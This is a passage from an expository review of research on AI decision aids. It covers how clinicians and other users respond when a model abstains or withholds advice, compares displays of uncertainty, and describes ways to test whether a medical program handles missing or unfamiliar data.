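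No clinician read a scan with the diagnosis withheld. The 16 scans account for 640 readings, so the gain would disappear if knowing about the abstention made clinicians wrong in 25 more of them, or about 4%. The researchers also chose the range and tested it on the same readings, so the estimate is probably too optimistic. All 20 clinicians they interviewed afterwards denied that the AI had misled them, so asking users how an abstention affects them may not be very informative either.

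Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, also simulated clinicians' reactions. They took real decisions from the emergency department records of two hospitals and used rules to determine when a clinician would accept a prediction. For example, the simulated clinicians always accepted warnings about elderly patients. When the model was more accurate than the clinicians, hiding its doubtful predictions gave better results than the clinicians achieved alone. However, when a prediction was hidden, the simulation kept the recorded decision. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that hiding predictions in practice could affect clinicians' trust and decisions, and that this needs more research.

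### Clinicians and a model that "defers to you"

Jabbour and colleagues tested the assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, which is commonly caused by pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways. A patient can have any combination of the three, and each cause has its own standard treatment. For each patient, the clinicians judged how likely each cause was and chose which treatments to give, if any.

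Every clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. A randomly chosen 125 clinicians saw a model's score for all three conditions. For the other 134, the model withheld some scores and showed "the model defers to you" in their place.

The researchers used the correct diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold. They picked out 28 of the 135 predictions, nearly all of them wrong, and added a few correct ones so that the gate would make some mistakes. No hospital could build such a gate, because a real one would have to work without the correct diagnoses, so it would withhold more good advice and let some bad advice through. But this design separates people's reaction to an abstention from the quality of the gate.

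The table shows the results for those 28 predictions. Miss rates cover only conditions the patient had, and false-alarm rates cover only conditions the patient did not have.

| | No AI | Wrong advice shown | Advice withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed treatments | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| False-alarm treatments | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
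| Missed diagnoses | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| False-alarm diagnoses | 28% | 44% | 21% |

Wrong advice lowered treatment accuracy by 12 percentage points, and withholding it recovered only five of those points. Withholding the advice eliminated the extra false alarms but did not reduce the extra missed treatments. The increase in missed treatments was statistically significant, although the remaining seven-point gap in accuracy was not.

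Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If both errors are equally bad, the total loss over 100 decisions about patients with the condition and 100 about patients without it is 71 without AI, 96 with wrong advice and 83 with the advice withheld. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, as in the infection example, the losses are 319, 424 and 419, so withholding the wrong advice barely reduces the loss. Jabbour and colleagues think that undertreatment may well be the more harmful error in respiratory failure.

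Withholding still looks better when we include the predictions that stayed on the screen. Clinicians' treatment accuracy on those was 76% without AI, 81% when the model showed all its scores and 83% when it withheld some. The average across shown and withheld predictions, weighted by the number of each, is roughly 73%, 75% and 77%. A hospital that looked only at this average would favor withholding and would not notice the extra misses.

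#### How secure is the finding?

The researchers had registered diagnostic accuracy as their main outcome before collecting data. On that measure, withholding bad advice almost completely undid the damage, and the rise in missed diagnoses from 39% to 46% was not statistically significant. The evidence against the assumption therefore comes mainly from the treatment decisions.

Another weakness is that the three patients without AI always came first, so tiredness or haste later in the survey may explain some of the extra misses. This does not affect the comparison between the two randomized groups with AI, where just as many treatments were missed when the system withheld wrong advice as when it showed it.

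Missed treatments rose about as much for physicians (11 points) as for nurse practitioners and physician assistants (10 points). But they rose by 13 points among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in their practice, compared with 2 points among the 78 who had. People may learn what an abstention means by using such systems. The experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be men and physicians. Given the similar rises across professions, being a physician cannot explain much of the difference, but age or something unmeasured might. The researchers did not test these subgroup differences for significance because the groups were too small.

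### Silence read as reassurance

Jabbour and colleagues suggest two reasons for the extra misses. Clinicians may have taken the model's deferral as a sign that the condition was absent. This resembles an omission error, although here the system displayed a message that the advice was missing. Clinicians may also have been subject to availability bias, the tendency to think something likely because it comes to mind easily. If the model gives a high score for heart failure and defers on pneumonia, the doctor may treat the heart failure and stop looking.

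The diagnosis results fit the first explanation fairly well. Clinicians who take withheld advice to mean "probably absent" will miss more real conditions but raise fewer false alarms, and the table shows both changes. The treatment results fit less well, because false alarms did not change. Clinicians also rated cases as slightly harder when the model withheld advice (1.27 on a four-point scale) than when they had no AI (1.17). They do not seem to have felt very reassured, so the second explanation may account for part of the effect.

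Silence can be a sign of higher risk, so reading it as good news can be a mistake. Under Chow's rule with the costs used earlier, the infection program refers patients whose risk is between 5.6% and 50%. On a ward where 4% of patients have the infection, a referred patient's risk is therefore above average. If the gate instead responds to unfamiliar cases, a referral may not indicate whether the risk is high or low. Doctors can't tell which meaning applies unless they know how the gate works, and few users of a commercial product will know that.

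### People did better when looking for animals

An earlier experiment had a more encouraging result. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people recruited online whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. A model had deferred on all 80 photographs, and its predictions were right for half of them. Each participant saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with only a message that the model had deferred, 20 with only its prediction and 20 with both.

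Participants were right 61.9% of the time when they learned only that the model had deferred, compared with 58.4% when they learned nothing. Seeing the model's prediction lowered accuracy overall. It helped a little when the prediction was right but hurt more when it was wrong, because the photographs the model got wrong were also hard for people. When the model was wrong and participants saw only its prediction, their accuracy fell to 41.9%, which is worse than guessing.

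Bondi and colleagues believe that the notice made people expect a difficult photograph and concentrate harder. They did not record how long people looked, so this is a guess. They also doubt that the result would carry over to other data, other uses of AI or people with more expertise.

Several differences could explain why the notice helped here and not in the hospital study. The participants had one question to answer, and when the model's answer was missing, nothing else on the screen distracted them. Looking harder at a photograph may reveal an animal in the grass, but a clinician who has already read the whole record may gain little from rereading it. The participants had also practised on ten photographs with the model's help, one of which it got wrong, and had written down what they thought its strengths and weaknesses were. The clinicians saw only an example about recognising objects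 in a street photograph.

The two results may also conflict less than they seem to. Bondi and colleagues report only overall accuracy, without separating missed animals from false alarms. Half the photographs contained an animal, so if the notice had made people say "no animal" more often, the extra misses and the avoided false alarms could have cancelled out. Something like this happened with the clinicians' diagnoses, where both kinds of error changed but accuracy hardly did. The wildlife study shows that telling people about an abstention can improve their accuracy, but it can't rule out that they took the abstention as reassurance that there was no animal.

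### Effects on the advice that follows

An abstention may also change how people treat the system's next recommendation. For *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) recruited 600 people online and analysed responses from the 455 who passed their checks. Each participant made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. For each decision, they gave a first answer, saw the AI's response and could then change their answer, but they never learned whether they had been right.

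For 242 participants, the AI abstained on two decisions chosen at random from the third through the sixth, showing the message "No advice available." The other 213 received advice every time. In the last two decisions, everyone received a recommendation, and the researchers counted how often people switched to it. All the advice was correct, so any difference between the groups came from experiencing the abstentions.

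The effect of abstentions depended on how people rated their own financial skill. Among the 115 who rated themselves highest, acceptance was 38.2% for those who had always received advice and 53.3% for those who had experienced abstentions. Among the rest, it was 73.4% and 68.1%, respectively. The difference between the two effects was statistically significant (*p* = 0.016), but the decrease among the less confident participants was not significant by itself. Participants' actual accuracy did not predict how they responded to abstentions, so self-rated skill seems to matter more than actual skill.

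The self-rated experts hardly became keener on advice. On questions they had first answered wrongly, both groups accepted advice at similar rates (61% and 57%) before the first abstention, or the equivalent point for the group without abstentions. Afterwards, acceptance was 67% for those who had experienced abstentions and 41% for those who had not. Wolczynski and colleagues conclude that abstaining prevented a decline, and they attribute the decline to the effort of weighing up one recommendation after another. The evidence for that explanation is weaker than the evidence for the main result. Self-rated experts did report less mental burden when the AI sometimes abstained, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for only about 2.3 points of the 15-point increase in acceptance.

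Another explanation is that the constant advice was annoying. When the system abstained for one group, it recommended a different good option to the other, even if their first choice was good. The group that always got advice therefore saw the system disagree with them about three times in the first six decisions, compared with once for the group with abstentions. The researchers found no sign that more disagreement led to less acceptance, but they could check this among only 55 self-rated experts.

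#### The cost of the missing advice

When the AI abstained at random, it withheld good advice, and people's final answers were less accurate. Over the four decisions in which it sometimes abstained, 83% of final answers were right, compared with 91% for people who always got advice. About 73% of first answers were right in both groups. The 83% is roughly what we would expect if people kept their first answer whenever the AI abstained.

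The instructions may have encouraged participants to treat the absence of advice as reassurance. Those instructions described an AI that gives recommendations "only when they would be highly valuable to you". Someone who has just chosen an answer and then sees "No advice available" could easily conclude that the answer needs no correction, but about a quarter of the time it did. The researchers did not ask participants how they interpreted the message, so this explanation remains a possibility.

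In the last two decisions, self-rated experts gave the right final answer 87% of the time if the AI had abstained earlier and 78% if it had not, though part of that gap was already there in their first answers. Everyone else was right 85% of the time if the AI had abstained earlier and 90% if it had not. A company that introduced abstention for all its customers might therefore see no change on average while its less confident customers did worse.

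Greater acceptance among confident users is also helpful only if the system withholds advice when it should. The instructions told participants that any advice they saw reflected "high-confidence, high-value input", which was true in the experiment. A system that recommends more strongly as its uncertainty rises will still show some of its worst recommendations, and users who have seen it withhold advice now and then may be less suspicious of them.

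### What could stop people from reading silence as "nothing wrong"?

Researchers have compared telling people that the system deferred with telling them nothing. Telling them worked better for the wildlife photographs. None of these experiments compared different ways of announcing an abstention, and Wolczynski and colleagues list other wordings, including giving a different reason or no reason, as future work.

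When the system withholds its advice, the most obvious option is to show a message that names the condition and warns doctors not to read the missing advice as reassurance, such as "Pneumonia: not assessed. This does not mean it is unlikely." This seems better than "the model defers to you", which a busy doctor could take as politeness. A stronger version, "pneumonia not ruled out", might lead doctors to treat more patients who don't have it, because it hints that pneumonia is present. A hospital where missing a case is much worse than treating a patient unnecessarily could accept that, but it should do so deliberately.

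Training has been partly tested, with a discouraging result. Before clinicians could continue to the cases with withheld advice, Jabbour and colleagues required them to select the statement that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that they should make their own assessment. Missed treatments still rose. Every clinician in that group took the check, so nobody knows whether the rise would have been larger without it, but one correct quiz answer is evidently not enough. Practice on cases where the model abstains and the condition later turns out to be present might work better. The small effect among clinicians who had used such tools before is a reason to try this, though far from proof that it would work. Training is often proposed for biases of this kind, but *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, which maps the existing reviews, found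 that they mostly recommend such remedies without evaluating how well they work.

Designers could also require the doctor to record a separate judgment on every condition the system has not assessed. The clinicians in the respiratory study already had to do this, because the form asked about all three conditions every time, and they still missed more. The effect could be worse on a real ward, where no form asks about the missing condition. However, the study's form treated "no treatment" as the default, since clinicians selected only the treatments they wanted. Requiring an explicit "no" to antibiotics whenever the program has not assessed pneumonia would change that default, but none of these studies tried it.

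The system could also default to hiding all of a patient's scores if it withholds any of them. This would make the hospital task more like the wildlife one and remove the visible scores that may distract clinicians from the missing condition. But the 28 withheld predictions belonged to 23 patients who also had 41 visible predictions, most of them correct. If those 41 raised accuracy by seven points, as the visible predictions did overall, hiding them would mean about 2.9 fewer correct decisions for each clinician who treated all 23 patients. Even if hiding everything restored clinicians' full unaided accuracy on the other 28, each would gain only about 2.0 correct decisions. Hiding all the scores could still be worthwhile where misses are much worse than false alarms, but only an experiment that counts the two separately could show that.

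## What can a system show in place of a firm recommendation?

A system that withholds a doubtful recommendation also withholds any useful information behind it. There are several weaker displays between a firm recommendation and no advice at all. For a patient with a 12% risk of infection, the infection program could show any of the following, from most to least directive:

- a recommendation with its confidence ("Start antibiotics. Risk of infection: 12%")
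- competing options without a favourite ("Treat now, or observe overnight and test again")
- evidence for and against a hypothesis ("For infection: fever. Against: normal white cell count")
- a signal that the decision deserves attention ("Please review this patient before noon")
- status information alone ("Temperature 38.6 °C. Blood marker missing")

Microsoft's AI design guideline *Scope services when in doubt* recommends asking a question or reducing the service when the system is uncertain about the user's goals. For example, an assistant that is unsure whom to call should ask "Do you mean Bill G. or Bill C.?", because a question can be less trouble than a call to the wrong person. The user can answer that question, but a doctor usually can't tell the program whether the patient has an infection. The choice of display therefore matters more when the uncertainty is about the case itself.

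### Recommendations with a confidence level

Some of the best evidence for showing a system's confidence comes from flight simulators. Ice on the wings or tail can make an aeroplane stall, and the right response depends on where the ice is. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches with a neural network that helped them detect and handle icing. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw continual updates of its confidence.

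The pilots who saw updated confidence had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work. A confidence display may therefore help people reject bad advice at the outset or abandon it after they have started to follow it. But this works only if the displayed confidence falls when the aid is likely to be wrong.

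Other results are mixed. In *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023) asked 201 people to identify plants and animals in 32 photographs. Everyone saw a model's suggested labels in ranked order, and about half also saw a probability and a coloured bar for each label. This information raised accuracy from 52% to 57%. However, the model's top label was right 59% of the time, so people would have done slightly better by always accepting it. Part of the gain may have come from people following the model more often, which doesn't protect them when the model is wrong. The researchers also cite a study in which confidence information improved accuracy only when users knew enough to complement the model.

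#### Numbers or traffic lights?

The format in which a system shows its uncertainty can matter as well. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026), 104 people answered customer emails about Wi-Fi adapters by choosing from eight prepared replies. An AI ranked the replies and showed its uncertainty either as decimal numbers or as traffic lights. For two of the ten emails, it ranked the right reply second.

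| Top two replies | Numbers shown | Lights shown | Correct with numbers | Correct with lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear gap | 0.50 and 0.24 | Yellow and red | 96% | 84% |
| Near tie | 0.57 and 0.43 | Yellow and yellow | 66% | 88% |

The researchers suggest that the red light steered people away from the right reply when there was a clear gap. In the near tie, two yellow lights made the replies look equally good, whereas the numbers still showed one reply ahead, which could act as a recommendation. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one email of each kind. The two formats also gave different results on an email where the AI's top reply was right, and the researchers could not explain why. Everyone saw some form of uncertainty information, so the experiment can't show whether either format was better than none.

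A coarser display can show users when to ignore the AI. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports on a mammography system that places each case in one of three zones. Two zones indicate a reliable positive or negative prediction. For cases in the third, the system suggests that radiologists rely on their own assessment. Sensitivity was 95% with this system (93% in the article's summary), compared with 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without AI.

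Radiologists may behave differently in ordinary screening, where fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer. In this study, about a third of the women whom unassisted radiologists cleared had it. Hall gives no separate results for the uncertain zone, so the gain may have come mostly from cases in which the AI's confidence was high. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, said that larger studies were needed.

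Designers often add explanations to recommendations to help users spot bad ones. *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (Zhang, 2025) describes an experiment in which 200 people guessed someone's profession from a short biography. Explanations of which features the AI had used reduced overreliance when the decision was easy, but became less effective as decisions got harder, and tended to increase overreliance in the hardest cases. To check an explanation, people need some idea of the right answer, which they often lack in the cases where they need help.

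### Competing options without a favourite

A program can also list the reasonable options and leave the choice to the user. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked 136 US clinicians with prescribing authority what an AI prescribing agent should show when it refers a case to them. In one scenario, the case was ambiguous because there were several evidence-based treatments and the medical literature did not clearly favor any of them. In the other, the AI had seen too few similar patients. These scenarios correspond to aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, respectively, though the survey did not use those terms.

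In the ambiguous case, 71.0% of clinicians preferred a summary of competing options, and 15.3% wanted the AI to abstain and show only the clinical data. In the unfamiliar case, where the AI lacked knowledge, support for the summary fell to 36.9% and support for abstention rose to 46.9%, still short of a majority. Clinicians therefore distinguished between the two kinds of uncertainty.

If the program has data on hundreds of similar patients who did about equally well on two drugs, the data support listing both. But if it has seen almost no similar patients, the best treatment may not be on its list, and the list can make the program's knowledge look more complete than it is. Even in the photograph experiment, the model's five suggestions didn't include the correct label for 5 of the 32 images.

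The survey measured what clinicians prefer, not how well they decide with each display. Preferences may be a poor guide, given that clinicians in the knee-scan study denied being misled by an AI that had misled them. Most respondents also came from one university-associated hospital system.

The competing options in the survey came with confidence scores, which could still make one option look preferred. If one drug scores 0.57 and another 0.43, a busy doctor may take the higher score as advice. The two yellow lights in the customer-service experiment are closer to a neutral list, and people did better with them than with scores. This result comes from only one email, but it suggests that designers who want a neutral list should give near-equal options the same prominence and vary their order.

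### Evidence for and against a hypothesis

Hypothesis-driven support lets users explore the evidence for and against possible answers without recommending one. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), Benk and Miller compared this approach with recommendations in an online experiment with 290 people. Participants judged whether a given theme was present in each set of 16 words. The simulated AI was right 70% of the time.

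Accuracy did not differ significantly between the designs, but people needed an average of 48.5 seconds per decision with hypothesis-driven support and 28.9 seconds with a plain recommendation. The designs also affected how much evidence people required before they accepted a theme. Benk and Miller measured this threshold as

*c* = −½ [Z(*H*) + Z(*F*)],

where *H* is the share of real themes that someone accepts, *F* is the share of false themes that they accept, and Z converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve. A lower *c* means that the person accepts themes on weaker evidence.

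*c* was 0.19 lower among people who got a recommendation than among people who had no AI. It was 0.34 lower than the no-AI level among those who also got an explanation and uncertainty cues, so these additions did not restore the threshold to that level. With hypothesis-driven support, *c* was 0.09 lower than with no AI, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The threshold can change with little effect on accuracy. Suppose someone accepts 70% of real themes and 30% of false ones, so the threshold, *c*, is 0. If *c* falls by 0.34 and they can still tell the two apart equally well, they will accept 81% of real themes and 43% of false ones. With equal numbers of each, accuracy only falls from 70% to 69%, but the person makes more false alarms and fewer misses.

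Benk and Miller call this change a hidden bias and recommend designs that keep people's thresholds stable. But a lower threshold can be an improvement, since people without AI were quite reluctant to accept a theme, and a low threshold makes sense when misses are much worse than false alarms. The problem is that a recommendation may change the doctor's threshold without anyone deciding that it should.

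The evidence for hypothesis-driven support is modest. Its effect on the threshold differed from that of a plain recommendation by only 0.10, and it took about two-thirds more time. People with more knowledge of the task were better at recognising themes, but their thresholds were no different. The tasks were word puzzles, so we can't assume the results apply to doctors.

### Signals that a decision deserves attention

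An attention signal marks a decision as important without recommending an action. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues tested such signals with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles. In some games, an AI showed players the best move at critical moments, a form of help the researchers call an action signal. In other games it only marked those moments as critical, and in the rest it gave no help.

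Action signals led to the best moves when they appeared, but players made more mistakes and took longer to decide on later moves without help. The researchers call this the "uncharted waters" effect. A player who follows the AI's move may reach a position that belongs to a plan they never worked out. Attention signals improved the immediate move less, but players also played better afterwards. Both kinds of signal gave better results than no AI.

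On a ward, a doctor who starts a drug because the program advised it may similarly be less prepared when the patient reacts badly the next day. A message such as "this patient's condition is changing, please reassess" would leave the doctor to form a plan, though this would take more time.

Attention signals gave expert players over 70% of the benefit of action signals, but gave less experienced players a smaller share. Poulidis and colleagues also think action signals may be better when there is little time, provided they are reliable. For example, a pilot about to hit another aircraft needs to know immediately which way to turn.

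The experiment shows that a recommendation can have drawbacks even when it is right, but it does not show how people respond to doubtful advice, because the chess AI's advice was highly accurate. An attention signal seems particularly suitable when a program can detect that a decision is urgent but cannot determine which option is best. For example, it may detect that a patient's blood pressure is falling without identifying the cause. But too many of these signals will also cause alert fatigue.

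### Status information

A status display reports a condition, such as ice on the tail, while a command display shows the action to take in response. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested both displays with 27 pilots, who each flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine pilots had a status display, nine a command display and nine neither.

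Accurate information from either display helped pilots, but those given wrong information did worse than those with no aid. Wrong information hurt performance especially with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter and Schroeder therefore concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. With nine pilots in each group, the size of the difference is uncertain, but the result is directly relevant because an aid is likely to be least reliable in unfamiliar conditions. However, a status display that wrongly reports ice on the tail can lead a pilot to the wrong action almost as easily as a wrong command.

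Zhang describes a similar comparison with 32 professional pilots who had to choose another airport in an emergency. One AI aid recommended airports, another showed hints throughout the flight about possible problems at each airport, and a third did both. A fourth system displayed the airport data without AI. In one scenario, the AI rated Hanover highest because it did not account for heavy traffic there.

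Pilots who had only recommendations chose Hanover significantly more often than pilots without AI. Those who had hints, with or without recommendations, chose it less often than the recommendation-only group, but still more often than pilots without AI. Because pilots had to check the recommendations, these saved no time compared with the hints. The AI had no information about traffic, so it could not have expressed uncertainty about it. The hints had the advantage of keeping pilots thinking about the airports for themselves.

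#### The lumberjack effect

These results fit a broader idea called the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, explain that more automation improves performance and reduces workload when the automation works, but harms performance when it fails. The meta-analysis behind the idea combined 18 experiments and found that harm seemed most likely once automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. This is roughly the difference between a status display and a command display.

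Researchers disagree about whether the effect occurs in real work. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested it with expert operators in a realistic nuclear simulator and argued that the evidence for it was weak in complex settings. Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. The meta-analysis is also only indirectly relevant to bad advice, because its main measure of failure was how well people took over after the automation had stopped working completely. Sarter and Schroeder more directly tested the different problem of an aid that keeps giving wrong commands.

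### Should people see a doubtful prediction?

These displays all give the user something, but the previous two sections mostly discussed withholding doubtful predictions. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) seems to support showing them instead. In its fact-checking experiments, updated in August 2026, the best policy lets the AI decide the cases it is confident about and gives people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction.

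Participants, who could look things up online, judged whether statements from Wikipedia were true. They saw GPT-4o's probability that each statement was true, which the researchers had calibrated using known answers. Let *x* be this probability and *V(x)* the chance that a person who sees it judges the statement correctly. A person who always chose the answer the AI rated more likely would be right with probability max(*x*, 1 − *x*).

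At *x* = 0.5, the AI is no better than a coin toss, but people were right 62% of the time. When *x* was below 0.33 or above 0.69, people did worse than the AI because they overruled it too often, so the best policy lets the AI decide those statements.

The case for showing the prediction on the remaining statements depends on *V* being approximately convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards. The average of *V* at several probabilities is then at least as high as *V* at their average, so people do better with separate probabilities than with one average for all the statements. For example, the researchers predicted 67.3% accuracy if people knew only that about 65% of all statements were true, and 73.2% if the statements were divided into three bands with average probabilities of 24%, 57% and 81%.

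A second experiment with new participants tested five policies:

| What people saw | Who decided when the AI was confident? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's exact probability | The AI | 74.9% |
| One average for all uncertain statements | The AI | 74.7% |
| One of three band averages | The person | 72.5% |
| The AI's exact probability | The person | 72.3% |
| Only the overall share of true statements | The person | 68.9% |

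The results support disclosure less strongly than the recommended policy implies. Seeing the AI's predictions raised accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points when people judged every statement, including those on which the AI was confident. When people judged only the uncertain statements, seeing the predictions made almost no difference (0.2 points, not statistically significant). The three-band display also showed 57% for every statement in the middle band, which hid the AI's individual predictions where it was least sure without reducing accuracy.

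#### When each approach works

Disclosing a probability works well when it is calibrated and people have information of their own. A calibrated 57% does little harm because it gives people only a slight reason to prefer one answer. In the respiratory study, the predictions that the researchers withheld were nearly all wrong, so showing them did much more harm. Withholding is therefore better when the number is unreliable, as it may be for a patient unlike any in the training data. This fits the prescribers' preferences fairly well, since an ambiguous case can have a well-supported probability near 50%, while an unfamiliar one may have no well-supported probability.

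Disclosure can also reduce people's effort. In the fact-checking experiment, measures of effort were 9% to 11% lower when people saw the AI's predictions, but the drop hardly affected the quality of their own judgments. Agarwal and colleagues cite another experiment in which more precise AI predictions reduced effort by nearly 40%, and people did better with a less precise AI. If effort falls that much, *V* may no longer be convex, and hiding some predictions can be best. A hospital would have to measure the change in effort among its own doctors, because people who check facts for a small bonus may respond differently.

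Agarwal and colleagues estimated that replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol with web access would reduce the share of statements that the best policy gives to people from 45.5% to 13.9%. That policy would be 86.7% accurate, compared with 86.4% for the AI alone and 83.0% if people saw the AI's predictions but made every decision themselves. These estimates assume that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. The researchers also checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that 12 were errors in the answer key.

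### An illustrative policy

The following policy for the infection program is an untested illustration. It uses the same losses as before, so referral is the best choice when the risk is between 5.6% and 50%.

| Kind and level of uncertainty | What the doctor sees |
|---|---|
| Familiar patient, risk above 50% | "Antibiotics advised", with the risk |
| Familiar patient, risk from 5.6% to 50% | Treatment and observation as equally prominent options, with the risk and the evidence for and against infection |
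| Familiar patient, risk below 5.6% | No alert, but a note in the record: "Infection assessed, low risk", with the figure |
| A missing test result could change the advice | "Blood marker missing. Please measure it before deciding" |
| Few or no similar patients | The patient's measurements and "Infection not assessed. This does not mean it is unlikely" |
| Few or no similar patients, and vital signs are getting worse | The same information, with a prominent request to review the patient now |

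If there is no time for the test in the fourth row, the program can average the risk over the possible results and use that average to place the patient in one of the first three rows, while still showing that the result is missing. In the last row, the display becomes more prominent because the patient is getting worse, not because the program is less certain, and it still does not favour any treatment.

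The program has to check for missing data and unfamiliar patients before it uses the risk estimate. Otherwise, an unusual patient with a groundless estimate of 97% would fall into the first row, and the doctor would get the program's firmest advice.

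## How can this failure be found in testing and in use?

The display policy for the infection program works only if the program detects missing data and unfamiliar patients. A hospital can test this by removing evidence from complete records step by step and recording the advice each time.

### Removing evidence in steps

The tester starts with past patients whose diagnoses the hospital knows. For each patient, they run the program on the full record, then delete the blood marker, the white cell count and the temperature in turn, running the program again after each deletion. The tester can also corrupt inputs, for example by replacing a fresh result with last month's or adding a result that contradicts the first.

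After each step, the tester records whether the program advises treatment, how firmly it words the advice, how drastic the advised action is and how prominently the advice appears. Each of these can fall, stay the same or rise. A request for the missing test or a referral that favours no option does not count as a rise.

Deleting results from complete records keeps the patients and the stakes the same at every step. Using records that were already incomplete would not, because many may belong to emergency patients whom nobody had time to test.

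Deleting an input can correctly raise the estimated risk for one patient, for example when a normal white cell count was the main evidence against infection. Across a representative group, though, the rises and falls should cancel out. Suppose a blood marker puts the risk at 60% for half of 1,000 patients and at 2% for the other half. The average is 31%, and without the marker, 31% is the right estimate for every patient, so the average stays the same. If the average estimated risk climbs as the tester deletes inputs, the program is treating missing data as evidence of infection.

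Average confidence in the more likely diagnosis should also fall or stay level when the marker is removed. In this example, it falls from 79% (the average of 60% for one half and 98% for the other) to 69%.

The number of recommendations can still rise for a good reason. Without the marker, all 1,000 patients are at 31%, above the treatment threshold of 10%, compared with 500 above it when the marker was available. The tester therefore has to check whether the extra recommendations have the lowest expected loss of the available options, including requesting the marker test.

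The closest published tests use images and video. *Evidence-Order Calibration for Selective Visual Reasoning under Progressive Loss of Question-Critical Evidence* (2026) masked more and more of the evidence a model needed to answer questions about images. Accuracy fell from 64% to 36%, and average confidence also fell. But within individual cases, confidence rose in 307 of 704 steps. Some of these increases may have been tiny, or correct because the masked part was misleading. Still, a user sees one case at a time, so a fall in average confidence gives them only limited protection.

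In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), cutting a video from 18 frames to 6 changed a model's confidence by less than 6%. Under the paper's ideal, confidence would fall in proportion to the lost frames. That seems too strict, because six frames may show everything needed to answer the question. A fairer standard would be for confidence to fall about as much as accuracy does.

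*When Confidence Fails* (2026) describes a related test that replaces the correct answer to a medical multiple-choice question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The test shows whether a model will choose a wrong answer when the original correct one has been removed. It does not show how the model responds to weaker evidence, because the description of the patient can stay the same.

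### Why averages can miss the failure

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Two versions of the infection program give identical diagnoses and differ only in their stated confidence.

| Missing inputs | Patients per 1,000 | Diagnoses that are right | Version A's confidence | Version B's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 90% | 94% | 88% |
| One | 60 | 80% | 84% | 92% |
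| Two | 30 | 70% | 74% | 94% |
| Three | 10 | 60% | 64% | 96% |

Version A's confidence is always four points too high, but it falls as inputs go missing. Version B has an inversion, because its confidence is highest for the patients it most often gets wrong.

Versions A and B are both right for 88.5% of patients, so average accuracy cannot distinguish them. Version B's average confidence is also 88.5%, so it looks perfectly calibrated. Expected calibration error, a common and more careful measure, groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. It is 4.0 points for version A and 3.6 for version B, so a hospital that relied on it would choose version B, which has the inversion.

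The measure misses the problem because 90% of patients have complete records. If the tester gives all four rows equal weight, the average gap is 4 points for version A and 18.5 for version B. Even this average can hide the direction of the change, so the tester should report each row separately.

### An audit of healthcare language models

Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, ran a test of this kind on language models handling simulated healthcare tasks, such as answering patients' messages. They wrote 40 scenarios and gave each one two wordings and five versions:

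- **Complete:** the information is clear and nothing is missing.
- **Missing:** a fact needed for the decision is absent.
- **Outdated:** an old summary repeats a fact that newer information has replaced.
- **Conflicting:** two sources disagree, or a patient plays down a worrying finding.
- **Late warning:** a sign of danger arrives after the request.

The model could answer, ask for clarification, abstain or immediately refer the case to a person. The right choice depended on the version of the request. For a routine request to renew a thyroid prescription, the model should answer if the record is complete, ask for the dose if it is missing, and refer the case if symptoms of an overdose come up late.

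The table shows how often each model chose an acceptable action when its prompt included safety instructions.

| Model | Complete | Missing | Outdated | Conflicting | Late warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 91% | 9% | 91% | 0% | 5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 91% | 28% | 94% | 12% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97% | 69% | 94% | 78% | 88% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70% | 44% | 61% | 41% | 19% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 53% | 97% | 42% | 84% | 78% |

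Qwen3-1.7B did well on complete records because it answered almost everything, including 91% of the cases that required a referral. Gemma did well when a fact was missing, but it also tended to ask for clarification when nothing was missing. Either model could look excellent in a test that used only one version of each case.

#### Recognising danger and choosing the wrong action

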